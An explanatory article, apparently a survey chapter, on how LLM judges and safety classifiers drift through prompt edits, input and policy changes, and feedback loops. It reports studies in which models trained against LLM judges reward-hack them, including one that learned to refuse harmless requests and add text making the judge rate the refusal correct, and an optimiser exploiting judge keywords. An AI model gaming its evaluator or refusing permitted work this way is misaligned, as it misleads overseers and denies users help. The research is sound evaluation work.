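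As with model updates, such figures need to be compared with how often the judge disagrees with itself on an unchanged prompt. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5, and converted the scores back. On one set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score under both scales 80.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time. When they reran the original prompt, Gemma repeated its scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 86.2% of the time. The reversal therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

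For safety judges, the rubric is often a written policy, and small changes in its wording can also change verdicts. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an AI agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking its terms of service. Claude Haiku classified this as unsafe when the policy said "must not" and safe when it said "is prohibited from". Judges can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same verdict when a policy change should alter it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) measures steerability, the share of verdicts that change when the policy does. It hypothesises that safety training fixes judges' verdicts on severe harms so firmly that changing the policy has little effect. A low share of changed verdicts may therefore indicate a problem after a change of policy, although it is the desired result after a rewording.

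### How small edits add up

Teams usually compare a new prompt with the one it replaces, which lets small changes accumulate. Suppose a team accepts any edit that changes at most 2% of yes-or-no verdicts. After 20 such edits, the current prompt could disagree with the original on 40% of items if no item changes twice. If each edit flips a random 2%, some verdicts flip back, and the disagreement is about 28%.

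Adding rules one at a time may also bring diminishing returns. *HERO* (2026) tracked the ratio of fixed to broken cases as several automatic methods revised code-generation prompts. A method that kept adding short rules drawn from individual cases fixed more cases than it broke at first, but the ratio then moved towards one to one. Methods that rewrote more of the prompt kept a better ratio. Judges may behave differently, but people often extend their rubrics in the same way, adding a clause after each complaint.

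### PromptOps: prompt edits as a repair

A prompt edit can also restore a judge's agreement with people after the cases it scores have changed. Kleinkop and colleagues built PromptOps to make such edits repeatedly and automatically. After each verdict, the system stores the input, the judge's score and any human feedback, and then makes four decisions.

1. **When to optimise.** A periodic schedule does so after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The alternative starts an optimisation when the average error over a window of recent items reaches a limit, then waits for the window to refill.
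2. **Which optimiser to use.** GEPA has a language model reflect on past verdicts and evolves a population of prompts. SIMBA adds rules or worked examples. Rubric Synthesis has a stronger model write 12 candidate rubrics, half of them from scratch. Two other methods search for the best set of examples to include. The system can also run several optimisers in sequence.
3. **Which feedback records to use.** By default, the optimiser learns from records that arrived since the last optimisation and tests its candidates on the batch before that. Another option divides the whole history into training and test records.
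4. **How to update.** The optimiser returns a revised prompt, or keeps the current one if it finds nothing better.

Kleinkop and colleagues tested this on streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations. People had rated each turn from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the average of the three ratings served as the reference. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed Gemma 4 26B. The researchers measured the judges' quality by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between a judge's score and the reference.

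The researchers induced drift by abruptly changing the mix of high- and low-scoring turns after item 214. They did not change the model or the human ratings. The table shows median results for one of three types of stream, listing each MAE followed by the improvement over an unchanged prompt.

| Judge and optimiser | Before the shift | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
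| GPT, Rubric Synthesis (small) | 0.38 (54%) | 0.67 (−8%) | 0.72 (−4%) | 0.48 (32%) |
| GPT, GEPA then examples | 0.41 (51%) | 0.49 (21%) | 0.51 (26%) | 0.51 (27%) |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium) | 0.35 (59%) | 0.58 (31%) | 0.52 (46%) | 0.47 (51%) |
| Gemma, examples (large) | 0.56 (40%) | 0.53 (40%) | 0.57 (34%) | 0.54 (32%) |

Across all three stream types, the optimised prompts' advantage over the untouched prompt shrank after the shift for all 12 combinations of judge and optimiser. By the end, all 12 were ahead again, though most by less than before the shift.

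No optimiser performed best in every setting. In an earlier comparison of 23 configurations without a shift, only two offered an efficient trade-off between error and compute for both judges. Results also depended on when the optimiser ran. With Rubric Synthesis, overall MAE was 0.53 on the periodic schedule, 0.47 with a sensitive trigger using a 20-item window, and 0.56 with a slow trigger using a 50-item window. That test covered only two optimisers, one judge and one type of stream.

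On another type of stream, a repair increased the GPT judge's error. A medium-sized version of Rubric Synthesis had cut the judge's MAE to 0.36 before the shift. MAE rose to 1.10 after the shift and to 1.33 after the update at item 265, more than twice that of the untouched prompt. It fell to 0.44 only after the last update. The default choice of records may explain why the update at item 265 increased the error. The optimiser tested its candidates on items 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so it could have picked the rubric best suited to conditions that no longer held. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect specialisation to old feedback but don't claim to have shown it.

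MAE also doesn't separate better judgment from a better-fitting scale. If most turns in a stretch deserve a 5, a prompt that raises every score slightly will reduce the error without helping the judge distinguish good turns from bad ones, and the gain will disappear when the mix of turns changes.

The experiments assume an immediate human reference score for every turn. A team with that much human scoring would have little need for an LLM judge. In practice, human feedback is sparser, arrives later and is more disputed. Evaluators may also change what they want, and the experiments did not test this.

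### Why a repair breaks cases that used to be right

A prompt applies to every item, so a rule written for one kind of error also affects cases the judge already handled well. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested generic additions to prompts on suites of 30 cases. Firmer formatting requirements helped two models extract structured data. But when Commey added generic rules to the prompt for answering questions from supplied documents, the number of cases Qwen 2.5 7B passed fell from 26 to 9.

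As with model updates, gains elsewhere can hide such losses. In *VeRO* (2026), one automatic revision of a software agent gained six tasks and lost six others, so the agent still passed 27 of 89. Learning only from mistakes seems to make such losses more likely. In *HERO*, the average ratio of fixes to breaks was 1.91 when the optimiser saw only failures and 2.23 when it also saw successes.

### A paired regression check

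The remedy is to run the old and new prompts on the same items and look at each verdict that changes. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 200 items with human labels:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt right** | 158 | 12 |
| **Old prompt wrong** | 14 | 16 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 86%, but 26 verdicts have changed, 14 from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. A paired test such as McNemar's shows no evidence of a net difference. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of previously correct items that are now wrong. Here it is 12 out of 170, or 7%.

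A workable procedure has five steps:

1. **Freeze a set of items.** Commey suggests 50 to 200, few enough to run after every edit. The set should include cases that the current prompt gets right and leave out those used to write the edit. In *VERSE* (2026), an automatic optimiser that tried its changes only on cases it hoped to fix repaired three tasks and broke two.
2. **Run the old prompt twice and the new one at least once**, with the same model and settings. The disagreement between the two old runs shows how many changes to expect from noise alone.
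3. **Count unparseable answers separately**, and keep the raw text so that someone can check whether the opinion behind it changed.
4. **Compare levels and order.** If scores have moved but their order has held, recalculate the threshold before judging the edit.
5. **Rerun and read every changed verdict.** In *VERSE*, five of nine changes seen in a single run failed to recur. A reviewer can sort the rest into changes the edit was meant to cause, improvements nobody planned, and regressions.

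Changed verdicts need to be read as well as counted, because similar rates of change can involve different kinds of change. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) re-judged 500 citations from two periods using the original prompts but a different tool environment. About 17% of verdicts changed for the earlier period and 16% for the later one, but the kinds of change differed, and much of the movement was into or out of "unverifiable".

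The team should also compare each new prompt with the one it used at launch, to catch the cumulative effect of edits. Even if none of 200 representative items regresses, the true regression rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, or 1,500 wrong verdicts in every 100,000.

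## Changes in the inputs and in the standard

Even if a team freezes its judge f, accuracy can fall because the input mix P(x) or the standard P(y|x) changes.

Slang can cause either kind of change. New words such as "doomscrolling" change P(x), because the judge starts to receive text that was rare or absent when its developers tested it. When an old word gains a new meaning, the correct label for the same text can change. For example, "gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult, so P(y|x) changed for posts that call someone a gammon.

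### Unfamiliar inputs

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 language models and classifiers on changing language. One experiment used 341 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence replaced one word of the first with a recent coinage of the same meaning. The label should stay the same, but GPT-4o's label changed on 9.4% of the pairs and GPT-3.5's on 14.9%. For Perspective API, a dedicated toxicity classifier, the figure was only 2.9%. Swapping in an ordinary synonym might also change some labels, so new vocabulary may not explain all of these changes.

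In the other experiment, the models labelled 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are violations.) Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older meanings of words. But the scores of a model that never flagged anything show that hateful posts also became rarer in the sample, falling from about 50% to 29%. F1 drops when violations become rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. The published scores imply that GPT-4o's recall was about 0.81 in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from about 0.31 to 0.36. The smaller share of hateful posts alone accounts for roughly four fifths of the fall in F1.

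A new input format can hurt a classifier's performance more than new words do. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small safety classifier built to check prompts and responses. Its F1 was between 66 and 86 out of 100 on eight standard prompt and response tests, but only 9.8 on logs of AI agents using tools. Two larger classifiers of the same type scored 8.3 and 7.3 on the logs.

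Monitoring the small classifier's confidence would not have revealed its errors on the agent logs. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy was below 10 points on the standard tests and 49 points on the agent logs. Pham and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 safety cases that they had rewritten in several formats, including conversations and agent logs. Its F1 on the agent test rose to 66.4. This suggests that the format was a large part of the problem, although a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67 on a test where half the items were unsafe.

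Replacing the system being judged also changes the judge's inputs. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick which of two answers to a difficult mathematics problem was correct. They trained one judge for each combination of three models and three training methods, using answers from weaker, mostly older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

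The mismatch between training and later inputs seems to matter in itself, whether or not stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. When Singh and colleagues trained the judges on the stronger models' answers instead, eight of the nine did worse on the weaker models' answers. Retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 percentage points. Losses were smaller on a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

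Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data, which would include any question written after launch. A general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge has no judge-specific training set to go out of date, but Fiedler's results with Mistral Large suggest that its accuracy can also depend on whose answers it marks.

### How an average hides a failing subgroup

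Suppose again that 2,000 of every 100,000 posts on a platform violate the rules, and that a classifier has a recall of 0.90. Of those violations, 100 are in Portuguese, and Portuguese-speaking users adopt a code word that the classifier doesn't recognise.

| Violating posts | Number | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 100 | 90 (90%) | 30 (30%) |
| All other languages | 1,900 | 1,710 (90%) | 1,710 (90%) |
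| Total | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 1,740 (87%) |

Misses in Portuguese have risen from 10 to 70, but overall recall has fallen by only 3 points. If reviewers label 200 violating posts a week, chance alone typically moves measured recall by about 2 points, so the drop would be easy to dismiss. A 3-point improvement in the other languages would hide it completely. Splitting the same sample by language would reveal the problem, because about ten of the 200 posts would be in Portuguese, and the number caught would fall from about nine to three.

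### DriftGuard

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, built a system to find this kind of local failure and repair it. It compares a recent batch of comments with a reference batch, using three kinds of monitor:

- The broad distribution monitor counts short sequences of characters in each batch and measures how far apart the two sets of counts are. The measure, Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 for identical distributions, and the alarm threshold is 0.30.
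- The harm-subspace monitor tracks one type of harm, attacks on people's identity, using human annotations of how common and how severe they are.
- The model-risk monitors track the classifier's uncertainty, its average toxicity score, its flag rate, and the share of all comments that are toxic but missed.

An alarm from any monitor triggers an update on 800 recent labelled comments. The selection favours hard cases: 35% are toxic comments with the lowest toxicity scores, 25% are identity attacks that the classifier is likely to miss, 25% are acceptable comments with the highest scores, and 15% are the comments the classifier is least certain about. The update uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves most of the original model unchanged.

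Xin and colleagues tested this with a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, in two settings. In the first, they trained it on comments from before 2017 in the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on comments from 2017. In the second, they trained it on Jigsaw, a different set of toxic comments, and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be difficult for classifiers.

On Civil Comments, the broad monitor measured a distance of only 0.08 and raised no alarm. Identity attacks had risen by 3.3 percentage points and missed toxic comments by 1.2 points, and the monitors tracking them both raised alarms. This supports the idea that a particular harm can grow while the text as a whole looks much the same. But these two monitors need human labels, and the readings from monitors that need only the classifier's outputs barely changed. On DynaHate, which differs much more from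 the training data, the output-based monitors raised alarms, while the broad monitor reached 0.28, just below its threshold.

The table shows the results of the updates. "Missed" is the share of all comments that were toxic and got through.

| Update | Civil Comments: recall | Civil Comments: missed | DynaHate: recall | DynaHate: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 7.7% | 71.1% | 15.9% |
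| 800 random comments, balanced by label | 85.0% | 5.0% | 81.7% | 7.9% |
| 800 hard cases | 87.8% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 8.1% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that choosing hard cases works better than choosing at random, but their figures for the random update contradict each other. They report lower recall than for the hard-case update but fewer missed comments, which is impossible on the same test set. The other two rows imply that 50% of the Civil Comments test set and 55% of the DynaHate test set were toxic. The random update's misses would then correspond to a recall of about 90% and 86%, higher than the hard-case update's on both datasets. Until this is resolved, the experiment can't show which selection method is better. It also doesn't include full retraining, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by updating the model instead.

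Part of the updated classifiers' gain over the original probably comes from moving the threshold. The original kept a threshold chosen on old data, while the updated ones used a threshold chosen on recent data to reach 85% recall. On DynaHate, the hard-case update reached that target, but the published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 71% of acceptable comments, up from 63%. The improvement on Civil Comments is smaller but more convincing, because recall rose by 3 points while the false-positive rate stayed near 21%.

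### New policies and changing norms

A policy revision changes the standard on a known date. Suppose the platform above bans something that makes up another 0.5% of posts, and nobody updates the classifier. There are now 2,500 violations per 100,000 posts. The classifier still catches 1,800 of the old kind, plus about five of the new kind that it was already flagging by mistake. Its recall drops from 90% to 72% as soon as the new policy takes effect, but its flag rate doesn't change.

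Giving a judge the new policy may not be enough for it to apply that policy accurately. Pham and colleagues tested models on two benchmarks that require a classifier to apply a policy supplied from outside. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B scored an F1 of 4.3 on one and 56.7 on the other. PolicyGuard-4B, which was trained to detect policy violations, scored 87.6 and 72.0, and GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 and 76.9. These results show that a classifier can work well under its usual policy and fail under another. They don't measure how much accuracy a judge loses when one clause changes, because the benchmarks test unfamiliar policies instead of comparing a judge before and after a revision.

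Social norms change without an announcement. Some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic, and groups sometimes reclaim slurs used against them. Di Bonaventura and colleagues don't try to separate such shifts from changes in topic and word meaning, which they note is hard to do.

The standard also depends on who applies it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which annotators agreed only moderately on whether implicitly toxic statements were harmful. It also cites a study in which people with a strong tendency to put themselves down labelled significantly more messages as harmful. A platform that hires a new labelling team could therefore shift its ground truth without editing the policy.

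### Criteria drift

Evaluators may also change their criteria while they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs and writes several automatic checks for each criterion, as code or as prompts for an LLM judge. The user grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

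Nine practitioners who worked with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. They received GPT-3.5 outputs for 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to name up to three well-known people or things and describe each in a sentence. Five practitioners wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first rejected any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns.

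People needed criteria to grade outputs, but they could work out those criteria only by grading. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice gave a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad. Labels like these look reliable but no longer record what the evaluator thinks.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because people adapted them to the outputs they saw. If they are right, replacing the model being judged could change the standard as well as the inputs. But the study didn't test this. It was small, covered single sessions before deployment, and didn't measure how many labels would change with the criteria.

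Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers weren't told that one idea appeared in both rounds. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero. Individual ratings were much less stable. Test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a single researcher's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. The importance researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. Zhang and colleagues call the result drift, but random inconsistency would explain it about as well.

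They also tuned an LLM evaluator to the first-round ratings and used it to select ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first. When they subtracted each researcher's change on the repeated idea, the difference became −0.16, and they concluded that the gain had been temporary. But the interval around that figure, −0.77 to 0.45, still includes the original gain. In a smaller exercise, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people's evaluations of model answers drifted over three rounds and that the evaluators continued to disagree. They tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not these were credible.

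### When frozen labels penalise a correct judge

After a policy revision, the labels in an anchor set still follow the old policy. Suppose the set has 500 violating and 500 acceptable items, and the new policy bans 40 of the acceptable ones. One judge still applies the old policy, while another applies the new one and flags 38 of the 40. The two judges agree on the other 960 items.

| | Judge applying old policy | Judge applying new policy |
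|---|---|---|
| Recall, old labels | 450 of 500 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| False positives, old labels | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 43 of 500 (8.6%) |
| Recall, new labels | 450 of 540 (83%) | 488 of 540 (90%) |
| False positives, new labels | 5 of 460 (1.1%) | 5 of 460 (1.1%) |

The second judge seems to have become much too strict when measured against the old labels, and a team that trusted those labels would undo a correct update. To prevent this, the team can record which version of the policy each label is based on, and relabel the affected items before using them to measure accuracy. The old labels are still worth keeping for detecting differences in how the two judges behave, but the team can no longer use them to decide which judge is right.

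Changing norms and criteria drift have no specific date that could prompt relabeling, so the team can periodically ask people to regrade a sample of old items without seeing the earlier labels. Some labels will change only because graders are inconsistent, so the team also needs to know how often the same people contradict themselves over a few days. If the new labels differ from the old ones clearly more often than that, the standard has probably moved.

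## Feedback loops between the judge and what it judges

Most of the changes described so far start outside the judge, such as when a provider releases a model, someone edits a prompt or slang changes. But a judge's own verdicts can also cause drift or hide it, because they determine which items people review, what later models learn from and what users bother to post.

| Loop | What goes in | What changes | What misleads | Main evidence |
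|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective labels | Human reviews of flagged items | Which errors people can see | Precision | Live platforms |
| Self-training | The judge's verdicts, or corrections to its flags | The judge | Accuracy on test data labelled the same way | Experiments |
| Optimisation against the judge | The judge's scores | The system being judged | The average score | Experiments |
| Adaptation by people | The judge's decisions | What people submit | Accuracy on data from before the last update | Theory and simulation |

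### Reviewing only what the judge flags

Many moderation teams have people review only flagged items. This produces selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which items get labelled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the problem in machine learning. Medical researchers have long called a closely related problem verification bias. If only patients with a suspicious first result get the definitive test, nobody learns how many ill patients the first test missed.

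Suppose 200 of 10,000 items violate the rules. A classifier's recall drifts from 0.90 to 0.70, and its false-positive rate drifts from 0.010 to 0.005.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 180 | 140 |
| Acceptable items wrongly flagged | 98 | 49 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 65% | 74% |
| Violations missed | 20 | 60 |
| Violations per 1,000 unflagged items | 2.1 | 6.1 |

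Reviewers who see only the flags would report that the classifier has improved. Appeals wouldn't expose the mistake, because people appeal removals, not posts that stayed up.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged items exposes the problem. If reviewers check 1,000 of the 9,811 unflagged items and find 6 violations, the team can estimate that the judge missed about 59 violations. Since it caught 140, its recall is about 70%. Violations are rare among unflagged items, so a reliable estimate needs a large sample.

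Outsiders can make this comparison on Bluesky, a live social network that publishes its moderation labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They also annotated 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had, which puts its recall at 22%.

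That recall figure is imprecise. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which also uses 1,000 random Bluesky posts, lists rates of 2.7% and 0.6% for them. The ratio of these rates matches the audit's 22%, which probably means 6 posts out of 27, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 41%. The researchers also did the annotation, and they may apply a different standard from Bluesky's staff. And a single audit can't show whether recall is rising or falling.

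The same benchmark includes the 1,000 unflagged posts that most resemble flagged ones. Checking these posts should find more misses for the same effort, but it can't measure the overall miss rate and will tend to overlook violations unlike those the service already catches.

Pinterest gets some of that efficiency while still estimating the overall rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. It samples from everything users viewed that day. Items with more views or a higher risk score are more likely to enter the sample, but every item has some chance. The estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. If the risk score deteriorates, the estimate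 becomes noisier but not biased.

Prevalence is the share of views that went to violating content. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar measure for YouTube, based on reviewers' decisions about a sample of views. Facebook (2019) argued for measuring prevalence because content that nobody detects or reports can account for more exposure than content removed too slowly. Prevalence can also rise because people post more violations, so a rise alone doesn't prove that the classifier got worse.

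At Pinterest, an LLM judge labels the sample, and this judge can itself drift. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the violations it reports are false. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate the judge's error rates on subsamples drawn the same way as the main sample.

### Training the judge on its own verdicts

If the team in the example retrains its drifted classifier on the classifier's own verdicts, the 60 missed violations enter the training data as acceptable posts. If people first review the flagged posts, they fix the 49 false alarms but leave those 60 labels wrong. Each correction changes a label from violation to acceptable, which trains the next classifier to flag less.

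The loss can compound. If each new classifier catches 90% of the violations marked in its training data and none of the unmarked ones, true recall falls from 90% to 81%, 73% and then 66% over three rounds of retraining. But a test set labelled by the previous classifier would show 90% recall every time. Assuming that the classifier catches no unmarked violations is pessimistic, because it can learn a general pattern and catch some that its training data mislabelled. Adding human labels for randomly chosen unflagged items could help it learn to catch the others.

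Judges can also acquire biases this way. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, a model's preference for its own outputs grows when it trains repeatedly on its own ratings. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) addresses a related case, in which judges trained on a stronger model's labels inherit that model's preference for its own style.

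Model-made labels can end up in the test data too. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, calibrated a code-quality judge against reference labels for 54 code repositories. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that people had labelled only 15 of them, and that the labels for the other 39 came from a model calibrated to human labels. A rise in agreement on such a test may partly reflect two models' labels becoming more alike.

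Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a model's approval of its own answers can diverge from their accuracy. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each grade-school mathematics problem and accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the kind of answer it had accepted. After two rounds, it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%. Its accuracy, which Zhou checked against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between approval and accuracy did not grow.

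The gap was so large partly because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning at length to keep its accuracy low, which left more wrong answers for the judge to overrate. When the model could reason and got 84% right, the gap was 9 percentage points. The effect also doesn't appear every time. With Gemma 3 12B, approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

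Zhou also had the original, untrained judge grade wrong answers from before and after a round of training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing, and the approval rate would have risen even with a frozen judge.

### Optimising a system against the judge

Teams use judge scores to choose between prompts, pick the best of several answers and train models. These uses favour good outputs, but also outputs that the judge overrates. An anchor set won't reveal this, because a frozen judge still gives the anchor items the same scores.

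Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before LLM judges were common. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for the humans and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

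They found a simple formula for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it for values up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which uses the scores to train the model itself, the formula becomes d(α − β log d).

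Larger proxies trained on more data led to higher gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later derived a law that includes the amount of preference data and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in its experiments.

LLM judges can produce the same rise and fall. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions, with an LLM judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers but did not influence training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Among the criteria that the judge newly marked as met at each checkpoint, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from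 63% to 75% in science.

With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. But a better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When comparing medical answers, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts if it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% if it didn't. Around 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the trained model wrote longer answers that covered more and contained more errors. The panel is made up of LLMs, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once.

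A stronger judge can also be fooled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Models optimised against judges that scored answers without reasoning first got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Models optimised against the best reasoning judges scored well with both. When the researchers read the outputs of one such model, they found that it was refusing harmless requests and adding text that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct. The same model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge.

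Ordinary accuracy tests would not have predicted which judges would fail. On a fixed test set, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect). Yet training against the larger judge made the gold judge's scores collapse, while training against the smaller one raised them.

Adding judges may not help much either. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to approve, still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs. Making a judge write down its own answer before comparing worked far better. It then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer. Writing the answer first only works if the task has a checkable answer and the judge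 can find it. On coding problems, it made a small judge worse.

A system can be optimised against a judge without any training. When Zhou's judge chose the best of 16 programs for each coding problem, the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%, but the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. Wahi used an automatic optimiser to revise a contract-analysis agent. The optimiser found that the judge responded to certain keywords, and the agent's pass rate on 47 cases reached 100%, compared with 68% for a version that did not exploit the judge.

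Some loops fail to improve anything. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) ran eight rounds in which a model redid its transcription of a table after a judge criticized it. The model did produce better versions, but almost no judging set-up identified them more reliably than chance on both datasets. Zhang and Yang tested another revision loop and also got a null result.

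### When the judge and the system share a lineage

A judge can overrate a system even if nobody has optimised the system against it. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text written by a larger one, and the student picks up the larger model's style. If the judge is that larger model or a related one, it may give the student higher scores than an unrelated judge would. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*. On a dashboard, it would look like an improvement in the product, for instance after a team trained the next version on data from the judge's model family.

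To measure preference leakage, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained student models on each set of answers. The original models then judged the students against each other. The preference leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average win rate that student gets from both judges in the pair. A score of 24% could mean that each judge gives its own student a 62% win rate, while the other judge gives that student 38%.

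| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

All these figures come from Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. With GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero for both kinds of student tested, and every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini. The effect clearly exists, but its size is hard to predict for any other pair of models.

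Style seems to account for much of the leakage. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut one pair's score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so asking them to identify those answers is not a useful check. Leakage also varied with the training method, from 23.6% when students imitated the larger model's answers to 5.2% when they learned only from its preferences between answers.

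There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. On AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard with a GPT-4 judge, three Vicuna models related to GPT-4 ranked an average of 1.33 places higher than on a leaderboard based on human votes. With only three models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When people adapt to the decisions

People also respond to a classifier's decisions. Suppose spammers can write a banned offer in two ways, and each month a filter learns to block the version that was common the month before. If the spammers switch versions every month, each new filter will miss all of the current month's spam despite scoring perfectly on the previous month's posts.

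Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ), the data it brings about itself. Repeated retraining means fitting each new model to the data that the last one produced:

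θ(next) = the θ that minimises average error on D(θ(current))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it creates returns the same model. Its predictions are then the best available for that data.

Suppose a bank predicts that 70% of a group of borrowers will default, so it charges them high interest, which pushes defaults up to 74%. The bank retrains its model and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. Using a simple model from the paper and illustrative numbers, the forecasts settle at 75%, where prediction and outcome match.

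In the same model, the bank would have a slightly lower average squared error if it predicted 83% instead of the stable point. Only 77% would default, so the forecast would be too high, but defaults would be more common and therefore easier to predict. So a model may minimise its performative risk partly by making people worse off.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

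ε < γ/β

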